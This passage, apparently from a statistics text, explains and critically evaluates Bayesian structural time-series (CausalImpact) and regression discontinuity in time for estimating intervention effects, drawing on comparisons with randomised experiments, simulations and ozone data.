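In the second step, the software combines the path with the prior. In the campaign study, the prior on the variance of the changes in the level had the weight of 32 observations. For example, if the prior estimate of this variance were 0.01 and the 100 changes in the current path had an average square of 0.02, the combined estimate would be (32 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.02)/132, or about 0.018. The software would then draw the new variance from a distribution around that value.

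Once the sampler has settled, each round produces one posterior draw. Brodersen and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds. With 500 time points and 10 controls, this took less than 30 seconds on an ordinary computer.

Each draw has its own set of controls, so the results average over many models. Suppose two areas, A and B, tracked the treated areas about equally well in the pre-period, and 60% of the draws use A and 40% use B. For the campaign period, the models using A forecast 120 clicks and those using B forecast 115, so the average forecast is 118. If each model's own forecast has a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation over all the draws is 3.9, because it includes the uncertainty about which area to use. An analyst who had settled on A would have reported 120 with a standard deviation of 3. Brodersen and colleagues object to the lasso, a popular method, because it selects one set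 of predictors and then ignores the uncertainty about that selection.

### What the forecast uses after the campaign starts

In the post-period, the software computes a forecast from each draw. It starts with that draw's last value of the level, lets the level take random steps, adds the controls' contribution and adds noise:

$$\tilde{y}_t = \mu_t + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \beta_j\, x_{j,t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad t > n$$

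Here $n$ is the last day of the pre-period, and the $x_{j,t}$ are the values observed during the campaign. Suppose one draw has a level of 20 at the end of the pre-period and uses a single control with a coefficient of 1.2. If that control has 50, 52 and 47 clicks on the first three days of the campaign, the forecasts are 80, 82.4 and 76.4 before adding the random steps and the noise.

The analysis uses the treated areas' clicks during the campaign only in the final step, when it subtracts the counterfactual from them. The previous section's Kalman filter moved the level by about 9.5% of each forecast error. If it had kept receiving the treated series during the campaign, a lift of 10 clicks a day would have raised the level by about 1 on the first day and about 5 within a week, so the counterfactual would have included half of the effect by then.

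### Difference-in-differences and synthetic control

Difference-in-differences is a simpler way to use a control. It subtracts the change in the control from the change in the treated region. If daily clicks rise from 100 to 130 in the treated region and from 50 to 60 in the control, the estimated effect is 30 − 10 = 20. This assumes that without the ads both regions would have gained the same number of clicks. If the treated region gained two clicks for every one in the control throughout the pre-period, a regression would forecast 120, and the effect would be 10. Difference-in-differences on the logarithms of clicks would also forecast 120, because it assumes equal percentage changes, but the regression can estimate the ratio from the data.

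Brodersen and colleagues also criticise difference-in-differences as analysts usually practise it. Most analyses compare only two periods, before and after, so they cannot show how an effect builds up and fades. Many treat the errors as independent from one day to the next, which makes the intervals too narrow.

Synthetic control also predicts the target from a weighted combination of untreated units, but its weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. In the original version, analysts choose the weights to match the treated unit on characteristics such as income or past growth, whereas Brodersen and colleagues use only how well the controls follow the target before the intervention.

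Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one would have caused problems in analysing the campaign. The target is the sum of 95 areas, and a weighted average of single areas cannot exceed the largest of them. Using clicks per head would avoid this problem. But a regression on industry-wide search volumes needs coefficients that convert searches into clicks, and these need not sum to one. A regression can also use a control that falls when the target rises, by giving it a negative coefficient.

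The restrictions do protect against some bad forecasts. Suppose that twice area A minus area B fitted the target well in the pre-period, when A and B moved together. If A then rises by 5 and B falls by 5, the forecast rises by 15, whereas a weighted average of the two would change by at most 5. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospital trusts, describes penalising negative weights and sums above one for this reason. The spike-and-slab prior favours few controls and small coefficients, which makes such combinations less likely but does not rule them out.

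### Three analyses and a benchmark

The benchmark came from Vaver and Koehler's conventional method for experiments on regions. It reduces each area $i$ to a single data point and fits

$$y_{i,1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, y_{i,0} + \beta_2\, \delta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_{i,0}$ and $y_{i,1}$ are the area's clicks before and during the test and $\delta_i$ is the extra money that the advertiser spent there. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the number of additional clicks per dollar, which was about a third. The areas without ads have $\delta_i = 0$, and they show how clicks would have changed with the season alone.

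Brodersen and colleagues ran three BSTS analyses. The first used the areas without ads as controls. The second instead used the volume of Google searches for keywords from the advertiser's industry, grouped into a handful of categories. Search volumes are public through Google Trends, so almost anyone could do the same for another intervention. The third was a placebo test, which treated the areas without ads as the target and again used industry searches as controls.

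| Analysis | Additional clicks | Lift | 95% interval for the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional analysis of the experiment | 84,700 | | 19% to 22% |
| BSTS, areas without ads as controls | 88,400 | 22% | 13% to 30% |
| BSTS, industry searches as controls | 85,900 | 21% | 12% to 30% |
| BSTS placebo test on areas without ads | | 2% | −6% to 10% |

The BSTS estimates are 4% and 1% above the benchmark. The placebo test found no significant effect, as it should.

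The model with control areas also fitted the weeks before the campaign closely, including a spike in clicks two weeks before the start and a dip just before it. Clicks rose above the forecast once the ads went live. The gap was largest after about three weeks and closed about a week after the ads stopped. In Vaver and Koehler's analysis, additional clicks stopped as soon as the spending did. If the two papers describe the same campaign, the extra week in the BSTS analysis could well be forecast error, which could explain some of the 3,700 clicks by which this estimate exceeds the benchmark. Either way, the estimated total is more credible than the exact shape of the daily effect.

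### Whether the experiment was unnecessary

The estimates are impressively close to the experiment's, but Brodersen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the method "effectively obviated the need for the original randomised experiment".

The BSTS intervals are about six times as wide as the experiment's. Brodersen and colleagues point out that the BSTS intervals are prediction intervals, which include the random variation in what the clicks would have been, while the experiment's interval covers only the expected lift. The BSTS model also uses one treated series, whereas the experiment compares 95 treated areas with 95 others.

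The BSTS estimate of a 22% lift, or 88,400 clicks, implies about 400,000 clicks without the campaign, so its interval of 13% to 30% corresponds to about 52,000 to 120,000 additional clicks. If the experiment's 84,700 clicks cost $3 each, the advertiser spent about $254,000. Each additional click then cost between $2.10 and $4.90 by the BSTS interval, and between about $2.90 and $3.35 by the experiment's interval. An advertiser who earns $4 from a visit would know from the experiment, but not from the BSTS model, that the campaign was profitable.

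The close agreement is also partly luck, unless the intervals are much too wide. With industry searches as controls, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 18,500 clicks. An estimate with errors of that size would come within 1,200 clicks of the truth only about one time in twenty. The experiment's result is uncertain by several thousand clicks, so the BSTS estimate may have been off by more than 1,200. The other BSTS estimate adds less evidence than it seems to, because it uses the same treated clicks. A much worse estimate, such as 13% or 28%, would still have had an interval that included the experiment's result.

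The test was also easier than most real uses of the method. Industry searches replaced the control areas, but the randomisation still decided where the ads ran. Brodersen and colleagues acknowledge that the method avoids the usual problems of observational studies when the treated market was chosen at random. Advertisers usually choose where and when to advertise, often because they expect demand to rise or have a new product to sell. Industry searches can reflect a busy season but not the effect of one firm's new product. The series being predicted was also a total for half of the country's market areas, in which local fluctuations largely cancel out. A single city would probably follow national searches less closely.

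The spike two weeks before the campaign appeared in areas with and without ads, so the ads cannot have caused it. It seems to have been specific to this advertiser, and industry searches did not predict it. If it had come two weeks after the start, the model with industry searches would have counted it as an effect of the ads, whereas the model with control areas and the experiment would both have accounted for most of it. Kerman, Vaver and Koehler (2016), in *Estimating causal effects using geo experiments*, illustrate the advantage of a randomised experiment with prices and promotions that the analyst doesn't know about. Leaving these out makes the experiment's estimate less precise but does not bias it, while a forecast that leaves them out can be both less precise and biased.

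The placebo test gives some protection against this, because an unexplained jump in the advertiser's clicks during the campaign would also have shown up in the areas without ads. But the test's interval runs from −6% to 10%, so a jump of 5%, a quarter of the estimated lift, would probably have gone unnoticed. The test also needs areas without ads, which an advertiser with a national campaign does not have.

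The people who designed the method also ran this test, after the experimental result already existed. They had to choose the industry categories, the expected number of controls and the priors, and they report one version of each. Nothing suggests that they tuned these choices to match the benchmark, but a test by outsiders who did not know the result would be stronger evidence. Google wrote in 2014 that it had checked such models against randomised experiments where these were available, but the paper reports only this campaign.

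Google's researchers continued to run experiments. Jim Koehler, a co-author of the 2015 paper, also co-wrote the 2016 article on regional experiments, which warns that just observing sales or clicks over time generally cannot reveal the additional effect of advertising. Kerman, Wang and Vaver (2017), in *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework*, still call the randomised trial the gold standard. They use the forecasting idea within experiments that have too few regions for Vaver and Koehler's method, sometimes only one with ads and one without. Their model is an ordinary regression of the treated total on the control total, fitted to the pre-period and then used to forecast. In BSTS terms, it has one static coefficient and a constant level. They consider CausalImpact more flexible and complex than such experiments need.

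### Later comparisons with randomised experiments

Few researchers seem to have repeated the test with other experiments. One exception is a 2015 study by Schellenberg and colleagues, summarised in *No Customer Left Behind* by Banta, Monohon and colleagues. It tested several methods against a large randomised trial of home energy reports, in which a utility compares customers' electricity use with that of similar households and suggests ways to save. Matching recipients with similar customers who got no reports overstated the savings by 89%. A Bayesian structural time-series model and a regression-tree model gave "highly unstable" results. That is a poor result for BSTS, although the summary gives no figures for it, and none of the methods had hourly meter readings.

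The size of the effect probably explains much of the difference from the advertising study. Home energy reports typically cut a household's yearly consumption by 1 to 2%, while the advertising campaign raised clicks by about 21%, with a BSTS interval extending nine percentage points to either side. A 2% saving would be undetectable with an interval that wide. In simulations by Brodersen and colleagues, the model missed lifts of 1% or less about nine times out of ten.

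Small effects are also harder to estimate with imperfect controls. Banta and colleagues studied a cooperative in Oregon that emailed energy reports to about 26,000 customers and had no randomised control group. Customers who got the emails and customers who did not both used about 1,000 kWh less in the later period, ten times the 100 kWh saving that the evaluators expected from the emails. A control series that captured 90% of the general fall would miss by 100 kWh, as much as the expected effect. The same 10% error would have mattered much less for a campaign that raised clicks by a fifth.

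Tests of other non-experimental methods have had mixed results. The method most similar to a BSTS model with controls is the comparative interrupted time series, which measures how far a treated group departs from its earlier trend, relative to a comparison group. Sims, Anders and Zieger applied it to four school programmes that had already been tested in randomised trials, and estimated its bias at only 0.03 standard deviations of school-level results. This is encouraging for methods that combine a group's own past with a comparison group, though the design lacks the moving level and automatic selection of controls of a BSTS model.

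Methods that resemble synthetic control have also done fairly well with very large numbers of units. *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (Nassiri, Bayati and Cooprider, 2025) checked such methods against six large experiments. Its approach made the estimates more accurate, but the machine-learning step introduced a bias that could change the conclusions. Such methods reduce variance but add some bias, often by shrinking coefficients. A spike-and-slab prior does the same when it sets the coefficients of weak controls to zero.

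A method can also succeed on one outcome and fail on another from the same experiment. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random set of computers while other users could choose to switch it on themselves. Using only the users who chose for themselves, and adjusting for their habits and the characteristics of their computers, they recovered the experimental effect on a general measure of performance. With the same computers, methods and two-week period, their best estimates for the outcome that the feature was meant to change were a fall of 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment. These were not time-series methods, and the data did not include earlier values of the outcomes, which a BSTS model would rely on. Even so, close agreement on clicks in one campaign is weak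 evidence about sales in the same campaign, and weaker evidence about other interventions.

The failed estimate easily passed a common check for whether an unmeasured difference between the groups could plausibly explain the whole effect, because the effect was so large. Passing that check is little evidence that the size of the effect is right, and the same is true of a BSTS interval that excludes zero.

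Only a large collection of experiments would show how often a method goes wrong. Such collections exist for advertising. *Close Enough?* (2022) tests other non-experimental methods on 663 treatment-control pairs from 563 Facebook experiments, chosen to represent large American campaigns. BSTS has so far been tested on one campaign, where it did very well, and one energy trial, where it did badly.

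## Simulated interventions, where the true effect is known

The advertising campaign and the energy trial each provide only one comparison of BSTS with an experiment, and a single comparison can look good or bad by luck. With simulation, a researcher can make as many comparisons as they want by generating a series, adding an effect of known size from some date onwards, running the method, and repeating this hundreds of times. If the method works, its 95% intervals contain the true effect in about 95% of the trials, and when the true effect is zero, it reports an effect in only about 5%. The share of trials in which the intervals contain the true effect is called their coverage.

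### Data generated by the model itself

Brodersen and colleagues generated daily series from January 2013 to June 2014, with an advertising campaign starting on 1 January 2014. Each series was the sum of a local level, noise and two controls, which were smooth waves with cycles of 90 and 360 days. The coefficients on the controls took daily random steps with a standard deviation of 0.01. The drift of the level and the standard deviation of the noise were both 0.1. To simulate the campaign, they multiplied every value from 1 January 2014 onwards by a constant factor, such as 1.1 for a 10% lift. They made 256 data sets for each of five lifts: 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. They counted an effect as detected if the 95% interval for the cumulative effect over six months excluded zero.

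The model missed lifts of 1% or less about 90% of the time, but it would find a lift of 25% in most cases. A lift of 0.1% is practically no lift, so if the model still reported an effect in about 10% of the data sets with that lift, its false-positive rate was probably closer to 10% than to 5%.

With a lift of 10%, the intervals for single days contained the true effect about 95% of the time, both early and late in the campaign. The estimates became less accurate further into the forecast, but the intervals widened accordingly.

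The researchers generated the data from a model with a local level and two controls whose coefficients changed over time, then fitted a model of the same form. Such a test can reveal a programming error or a badly chosen prior, but not how the method performs on real series, whose levels may not move in independent steps of constant typical size.

In one further simulation, Brodersen and colleagues broke this match by tripling the standard deviation of one component's random steps ninety days into the campaign, and accuracy fell sharply. They identify the component as the coefficients in their text but as the level in the caption of their graph. Either way, by the end of June it would typically have moved about 2.2 times as far as it would have with the original standard deviation. If it accounted for all of the forecast error, a 95% interval based on the original standard deviation would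 contain the true value only about 62% of the time.

### Forty observations and no controls

In *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis*, Waken, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a rival to CausalImpact that models several subgroups of a population together, and ran CausalImpact on 3,000 simulated data sets. Each data set had nine series, one for each combination of two groupings with three levels each, such as three age groups in three regions. There were 40 observations before the intervention and 20 after it, with no control series and no seasonal pattern. In 300 of the data sets the intervention had no effect.

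They tried two priors for the drift. One was the package default. For the other, they estimated the drift from each series' own pre-period and supplied that as the prior guess. These are the results for the average effect over the post-period:

| | Prior scaled to the data | Package default |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets without an effect where CausalImpact reported an overall effect | 20% | 73% |
| Coverage for single series | 71–73% | 32–36% |
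| Coverage for the average of all nine series | 79–86% | 19–27% |
| False differences between groups | 7–8% | 42–45% |

The rival method reported an overall effect in 2.3% of the data sets that had none.

These data also suited CausalImpact's model, since each series was a randomly moving level plus normal noise, which is a local level model. The main problem was the size of the drift. The true drift in this design works out at about 0.26 standard deviations of the pre-period data for a single series and 0.35 for the average of all nine, while CausalImpact's default guess is 0.01.

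Estimating the drift from the data helped, but 40 observations are too few to do it reliably. For 38 to 40% of the single series, the estimate fell to the minimum that Waken and colleagues had set, which was the default of 0.01. If those series did as badly as series generally did under the default, the others had coverage of about 96%. The same calculation for the average of all nine series gives about 93%. The poor coverage therefore seems to come mostly from series in which the level happened to look steady before the intervention.

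CausalImpact's estimates for single series were also less accurate, with a typical error of 1.29 to 1.37, compared with 0.75 to 1.05 for the rival method. Much of this gap is unavoidable for a method that forecasts one series from its own past, because even with the exact drift known, the typical error would have been about 1.10. The rival method uses all nine series at once, includes the post-period data, and pulls its estimates towards zero. As a result, it understates large effects that build up gradually. Its estimate for the group with the strongest effect was about 20% too low at the last time point.

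### What the package assumes by default

The CausalImpact defaults that matter here are a very steady level, no slope, no season and static coefficients. They still applied in version 1.4.1, which Google published in September 2025. The manual page, Google's *Inferring causal impact using structural time-series models*, describes the level's default drift setting of 0.01 as typical for stable data that the controls predict well, such as web searches or sales in high quantities. It recommends 0.1 as the safer option when in doubt, though this sometimes makes the intervals unrealistically wide.

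The simulations by Brodersen and colleagues used a prior guess of 0.1 and time-varying coefficients, so their results support the manual's safer setting but don't show how the package performs with its defaults.

The prior guess can be hard to correct with data. In the package's source code, Brodersen gives it the weight of 32 observations. With a pre-period of 40 observations, each round of the Gibbs sampler combines the level's 39 steps with 32 imaginary steps of the prior size. If the prior size is close to zero, this multiplies the drift by about √(39/71), or 0.74. The software uses this smaller drift to draw the next path, which is therefore smoother, and the drift keeps shrinking until the data counteract the prior. With a pre-period of 365 days, the factor is 0.96, so the default does much less harm.

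Assuming too small a drift makes the forecast interval too narrow. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the true drift is 0.1, but the analyst assumes 0.01. Thirty steps ahead, the forecast-variance formula from the seat-belt section, $1 + P + (h-1)q$, gives a variance of 1.01, while the actual variance of the forecast error is about 1.80. Of the 0.79 difference, about 0.29 comes from the level's movement after the intervention. The other 0.50 is already present when the forecast starts, because with the drift set too low, the filter gives too much weight to old observations and its estimate lags behind the true level.

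The effect on coverage depends on whether the interval is for a single step or for an average. These figures assume a long pre-period and a drift that the analyst fixes in advance:

| Assumed drift (true drift 0.1) | Interval for the average effect over 30 steps | Coverage of that interval | Coverage at step 30 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.41 | 39% | 86% |
| 0.05 | ±0.65 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.1 | ±0.95 | 95% | 95% |
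| 0.2 | ±1.56 | over 99% | 99% |

At a single step, most of the forecast error is noise, and the model gets the size of that noise right. Averaging over thirty steps cancels most of the noise and leaves the error in the level. A model can therefore have good intervals for single days and bad ones for the average or total, which are usually the numbers an analyst reports. In the data of Waken and colleagues, with the prior scaled to each series, CausalImpact's intervals covered the true effect 84 to 97% of the time for single time points, but only 71 to 73% of the time for the average effect on a single series. The 95% coverage that Brodersen and colleagues found was also for single days.

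Drift in the package is relative to the standard deviation of the whole pre-period series, whereas drift in the table is relative to that of the noise. If the controls explain 80% of the variance, the expected share under the package's prior, the noise's standard deviation is about 0.45 times that of the series. The default of 0.01 then corresponds to 0.022 in the table, and the safer 0.1 corresponds to 0.22. Good controls also account for much of the movement that the level would otherwise have to follow, so the default is riskiest without them.

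*Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products* (2020) tested a more extreme case, a model with no trend component. The paper extends BSTS to several products whose sales affect each other. When the fitted model matched the simulated data, its 95% intervals had 95% coverage. Without the trend, coverage fell to between 82.0% and 88.6%, and the intervals were equally wide at every time horizon. When the true effect was small, the estimates from the model without a trend often indicated an effect anyway, because they were biased and their intervals were narrow.

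*Let Time Tell* (2026), which also proposes a rival method, simulated monthly series with a seasonal pattern and a smooth trend, and gave each method between 12 and 120 months of pre-period data. CausalImpact's coverage changed sharply with the length of the pre-period, dropping below 95% at intermediate lengths and then recovering. The paper attributes this to the package re-estimating the model's components at each length. The prior may also contribute, because with a few years of data the model's estimate of the level can look precise while the prior still keeps the drift small. The methods differed more in coverage than in the accuracy of their estimates.

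Leaving out seasonality can produce a false effect. Suppose a shop sells 100 units on weekdays and 150 on weekend days, and a change that has no effect begins on a Saturday. Four of the first nine days are weekend days, so sales average 122 a day. A model without seasonality forecasts about 114, the average over a whole week, so the estimated effect is 8 extra units a day. Over exactly two weeks this error disappears, but the model still treats the weekly pattern as noise, which makes the interval too wide. CausalImpact can include one seasonal cycle. To account for both a weekly and a yearly cycle in daily data, an analyst has to build the model in bsts, the package that CausalImpact runs on, or find controls that share the yearly pattern.

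The package also has no option for a slope, so without controls it forecasts a flat line. A steady decline then looks like an effect of the intervention, as it did in the seat-belt data.

Static coefficients make the interval too narrow if the relation between the target and its controls changes, because the model omits the error this change adds (about 65 clicks a day after six weeks in the previous section's example). The model's level can follow some of the past change, but very little if the prior on the drift is tight.

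### Good coverage from intervals that are too wide

Coverage can also make a method look better than it is. In *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions*, Stockton, Kahn and colleagues (2026) studied cases where another event disturbs the series before the intervention. They wanted to estimate how Texas's 2021 ban on abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy affected the number of documented pregnancies. The earlier disturbance was the pandemic, which had begun the year before and whose effect had an unknown shape.

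Their simulated series had 39 counts, with a disturbance at the 20th and the intervention at the 30th. They reported twelve settings, with 500 runs each, that varied the shape and strength of the disturbance and the size of the intervention's effect. CausalImpact's intervals for the cumulative effect reached 95% coverage, within simulation error, in eight of the twelve. In the other four, coverage was 89%, 49%, 40% and 0.4%. The lowest figure came from a strong disturbance followed by an intervention with no effect, where CausalImpact reported a nonexistent effect in almost every run.

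Stockton and colleagues argue that CausalImpact sometimes reached 95% coverage only because its intervals were wide enough to cover large biases. If a forecast is 300 too high and its interval extends 500 either way, the interval contains the truth, but the analyst could not tell an effect of 200 from no effect. In ten of the twelve settings, CausalImpact's estimates varied more from run to run than those from their proposed method, and in the worst case nearly four times as much.

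Their method fits many models, each with a different shape for the earlier disturbance, and weights them by how well they predict. It did better overall, but it also failed in one setting, where the disturbance had a shape that none of the models included and coverage was about 40%. CausalImpact was further disadvantaged because it assumes normally distributed outcomes and the data were counts.

A short, disturbed series may not contain enough information for any method to estimate the effect. In the Texas data, one version of the proposed method estimated 42,000 extra documented pregnancies, with an interval from 55,000 fewer to 152,000 more. Analysts can at least give the model a series that tracks the disturbance. For Texas, the candidates included COVID-19 cases and the share of deaths due to COVID-19.

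### Placebo tests on earlier dates

An analyst never knows the true effect of a real intervention, but does know that it had no effect until it happened or people learned about it. The placebo test that CRAN's vignette recommends relies on this. The analyst removes all data from the real intervention onwards, pretends the intervention happened on an earlier date, and forecasts from that date for as long as the real post-period. The true effect over the forecast is zero, unless another event disturbed the data.

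A single placebo test is weak evidence, because a model with a false-positive rate of 20% would pass it four times out of five. CausalImpact had that rate with the scaled prior in the data of Waken and colleagues. With ten separate placebo periods, such a model would fail at least two tests about 62% of the time, compared with about 9% for a model with the correct rate of 5%. Ten thirty-day periods require 300 days of data, plus the data needed to fit the model before the first period. If the periods overlap, their errors are correlated and each additional test adds less evidence.

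The sizes of the placebo estimates are more informative than the number of failures. Suppose the average effects in ten placebo periods have a standard deviation of 6 units, but the package reports a standard deviation of 2 for the real intervention. The interval for the real effect should then be about three times as wide as reported. This comparison works best when the placebo pre-periods are nearly as long as the real one, since coverage can change with pre-period length.

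Stockton and colleagues use a fictional intervention for a different purpose, to check for anticipation. They suggest placing it before the real one and estimating the effect between the two dates. If an effect appears, people may have reacted early, and the analyst can move the start of the post-period back to when the intervention was proposed or passed.

When counting failures, the analyst should check whether the interval excludes zero and not rely on the package's p-value. According to Google's manual, the interval corresponds to a two-sided test and the p-value to a one-sided test. The package calculates the p-value in the direction of the estimate, so with no effect and a correct model, it falls below 0.05 about 10% of the time. Brodersen's code for printing the summary then subtracts the p-value from one and labels the result the probability of a causal effect. With no effect, this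 number averages about 75%.

### Changing the prior and the controls

The simplest check on the drift is to run the analysis with the prior at 0.01 and again at 0.1. In the table above, the interval around an estimated average effect of 0.6 would exclude zero with an assumed drift of 0.01 but not with 0.05. The conclusion then depends on how steady the level is. The data may not be enough to determine this, but the placebo periods can help by showing which setting gives intervals that contain zero about 95% of the time.

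Stitch Fix's *Making Causal Impact Analysis Easy* (2016) introduced MarketMatching, an R package that shows how the forecast error in the pre-period changes with the drift prior. Forecasts used to compare priors should reach as far ahead as the real post-period, because a model with a large drift can forecast well one day ahead by following every recent change and still forecast poorly thirty days ahead.

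The rival method of Waken and colleagues has the same weakness. When its prior for the subgroups' drift was too tight, it found false differences between groups in 15% of comparisons, compared with 3 to 4% under most of the other priors. When the prior was too loose, it detected 72% of the true differences with the strongest effects, down from 81%. A loose prior reduces power somewhat, but that is usually a smaller problem than reporting effects that don't exist.

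The analyst can drop one control at a time and check whether the estimate changes by more than its uncertainty would explain. If it does, the result depends on that control, and the analyst needs a good reason to believe that the intervention did not affect it. Replacing the whole set of controls is a stronger check. In the advertising study, the estimated lift barely changed when industry searches replaced the control areas.

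Stockton and colleagues suggest testing each control by treating it as the target and estimating the intervention's effect on it. This would have exposed the mistake in harlecin's seat-belt analysis, where the law had cut one of the controls by about 23%. The test can easily miss smaller effects. If the interval for a control runs from −6% to 6%, the intervention could have changed the control by 5%, and the estimate for a target that follows it proportionally would be wrong by about the same amount.

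### The smallest effect an analysis could find

Brodersen and colleagues point out that an analyst can also use a hypothetical past intervention to find how large an effect would have to be for the model to detect it. The interval around an estimate excludes zero only if the estimate exceeds 1.96 times the standard deviation of the estimated average effect from such a run. The model would miss a true effect of exactly that size half the time, because random error is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. To be detected four times out of five, a true effect has to be about 2.8 standard deviations.

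In the advertising study's placebo test, for example, the interval ran from −6% to 10%, which implies a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The campaign would therefore have needed a lift of about 11% for the model to detect it four times out of five, and its actual lift was about 21%.

The length of the post-period also matters. For a local level with noise of standard deviation 1, the variance of the estimated average effect over $H$ periods is approximately

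$$\frac{1}{H} + P + \frac{qH}{3}$$

The first term shrinks as the noise averages out, and the last grows as the level drifts. The sum is smallest when $H = \sqrt{3/q}$, which is about 17 periods for a drift of 0.1 and 9 for a drift of 0.2. With a drift of 0.1 and a constant effect, the smallest effect the model would detect 80% of the time is 1.45 over 7 days, 1.30 over 17, 1.35 over 30 and 1.80 over 90. Waiting for more data therefore helps only up to a point, unless good controls keep the drift small.

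If a shop sells 100 units a day, with noise of 5 units, an effect would have to be about 7% for the analysis to find it reliably after thirty days. If the owner expects a promotion to raise sales by 2%, the analysis will probably find nothing whether or not the promotion works. The owner could look for controls that explain more of the noise, or run the promotion in a random half of several shops.

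## Regression discontinuity in time, tested on air pollution data

Regression discontinuity in time (RDiT) avoids the long forecasts of a BSTS analysis, but using a date as the cut-off creates several problems that an ordinary regression discontinuity design (RD) does not have.

### A cut-off in size

Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, explain the ordinary regression discontinuity design with an imaginary rule that requires power plants with a capacity above 1,000 megawatts to install pollution controls. A 3,000-megawatt plant may differ from a 100-megawatt plant in age, fuel and surroundings, so comparing the air near all plants above the cut-off with the air near all those below it would mix up these differences with the effect of the rule. Plants of 990 and 1,010 megawatts are nearly alike, except that only the larger one has to install the controls. If pollution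 near plants drops sharply as capacity crosses 1,000 megawatts, the rule is the likely reason.

The analyst has to assume that, without the rule, pollution would change smoothly with plant size. Larger plants may well pollute more, so the analyst fits a line to the plants on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap between the two lines there. The bandwidth is the maximum distance from the cut-off at which a plant is included. A narrow bandwidth keeps the plants similar but leaves fewer of them. More data solves this problem. If 20 plants lie between 990 and 1,010 megawatts in one country, ten countries with the same rule might have 200, and the analyst need not use plants of 900 or 1,100 megawatts.

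### A cut-off in time

Now suppose that every plant has to install the controls on the same date, whatever its size. No plant is exempt, so the analyst can only compare the air before that date with the air after it. *Temporal Discontinuity Designs*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets out the usual regression. With control variables added, it is

$$y_t = \alpha + \tau D_t + \beta_1 (t-c) + \beta_2 (t-c) D_t + \gamma x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad |t-c| \le h$$

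Here $y_t$ is pollution on day $t$, $c$ is the date of the intervention, and $D_t$ is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The slope is $\beta_1$ before $c$ and $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ after it. The controls $x_t$ include temperature and the day of the week, and $h$ is the bandwidth in days. The estimated effect is the jump $\tau$. For example, if the line before the intervention reaches 50 units at $c$ and the line after it starts at 44, the jump is −6, regardless of how steeply pollution was already falling.

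Only about 60 days lie within 30 days of an intervention, so a larger sample has to come from a wider window. Hausman and Rapson reviewed fourteen RDiT studies and found that most used at least two years of data. Several used eight years or more, long enough for other regulations, new factories or a recession to also change pollution.

Measuring more often hardly helps, because readings taken close together are similar. Suppose that half of any unusual pollution remains a day later. Thirty daily readings then contain about as much information about the average as ten independent readings. Hourly measurement over the same thirty days gives 720 readings, but they still contain only about as much information as ten independent ones.

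A date can work as an ordinary cut-off if many people fall on either side of it. Hausman and Rapson give the example of Koichiro Ito's study of an electricity rebate, which went only to customers who had opened their accounts before a certain date. The utility set that date afterwards, so nobody could have opened an account early to qualify. Ito could compare many customers who signed up just before the date with many who signed up just after it, and a larger utility would have had even more.

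Controls also serve a different purpose in RDiT. In a valid ordinary RD, the units on either side of the cutoff are alike, so controls only make the estimate more precise. But if a rule starts on a Monday, the day before is a Sunday, and pollution would have changed between those days even without the rule. Leaving out the day of the week could therefore bias the estimate. All but one of the fourteen studies included controls of this kind.

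### Simulated rules on real ozone data

To test RDiT against a known effect, Hausman and Rapson used daily ozone readings from 108 American monitors for 1989 to 2006. They left out California, where an earlier study had found a real jump. They chose ten start dates at random and, for each date, subtracted 0.2 from the logarithm of every reading from then on, a fall of 18% in ozone. This gave 1,080 estimates, one for each combination of monitor and date. The data still contained the effects of real weather, seasons and any other regulations that had affected each place.

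They compared five methods, all with controls for weather and season:

- One polynomial, a curve that can bend several times, fitted to the eight years around the date. A statistical criterion chose the number of bends.
- Two such curves, one for each side of the date.
- A straight line fitted to the 30 days on either side.
- A two-step version of the 30-day line.
- A regression on monthly averages over eight years, to see what daily data added.

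They then repeated the exercise with effects that ended after a year, ended after a month, or built up steadily over the first week. The analyst in the simulation always assumed a constant effect. The table gives the average estimates for the ozone data, and its last column gives the standard deviation of the estimates when the effect was constant.

| Method | Constant effect of −0.2 | Ends after a year | Ends after a month | Builds up over a week | Spread |
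|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One polynomial, eight years | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.11 |
| Separate polynomials, eight years | −0.21 | −0.29 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.11 |
| Line, 30 days each side | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Two-step line, 30 days each side | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.11 | 0.26 |
| Monthly averages, eight years | −0.19 | −0.15 | about 0 | −0.19 | 0.10 |

When the intervention's effect is constant, every method's estimate is correct on average. The monthly regression does as well as the daily polynomial, so using daily data helped little here.

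However, an analyst with one city and one date gets only one estimate, and the 30-day line's estimates vary a lot. If their spread of 0.29 is a fair measure of a single study's error, a real 18% fall would be statistically significant only about one time in ten. The fall would have to be about 56% to be detected four times out of five with the 30-day line, compared with 27% for the eight-year polynomial.

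The 30-day line is so imprecise partly because it allows for a trend. If the daily noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, and there are $h$ days on each side, the estimated jump has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{8/h}$. A plain difference between the two averages would have half that, $\sqrt{2/h}$. With 30 days the first formula gives 0.52, and Hausman and Rapson found 0.51 when they ran the same regression on 1,000 series of random noise. Halving the standard deviation would take 120 days on each side.

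Most of the information comes from the days next to the cut-off. The first day after the cut-off has about four times the weight it would have in a plain average. The weight falls steadily to zero about 20 days out and then becomes negative, because a high reading near the end of the window tilts the line upwards and lowers its starting point. This is why the line gives only −0.11 when the effect takes a week to build up.

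### The two-step regression for weekdays and weather

A short window leaves few days to estimate the controls. Hausman and Rapson's weather controls alone have twelve coefficients, and the day-of-week controls add six. Once the jump, the linear time trend and the month effects are included, a regression using 30 days on each side has to estimate more than 20 coefficients from about 60 days.

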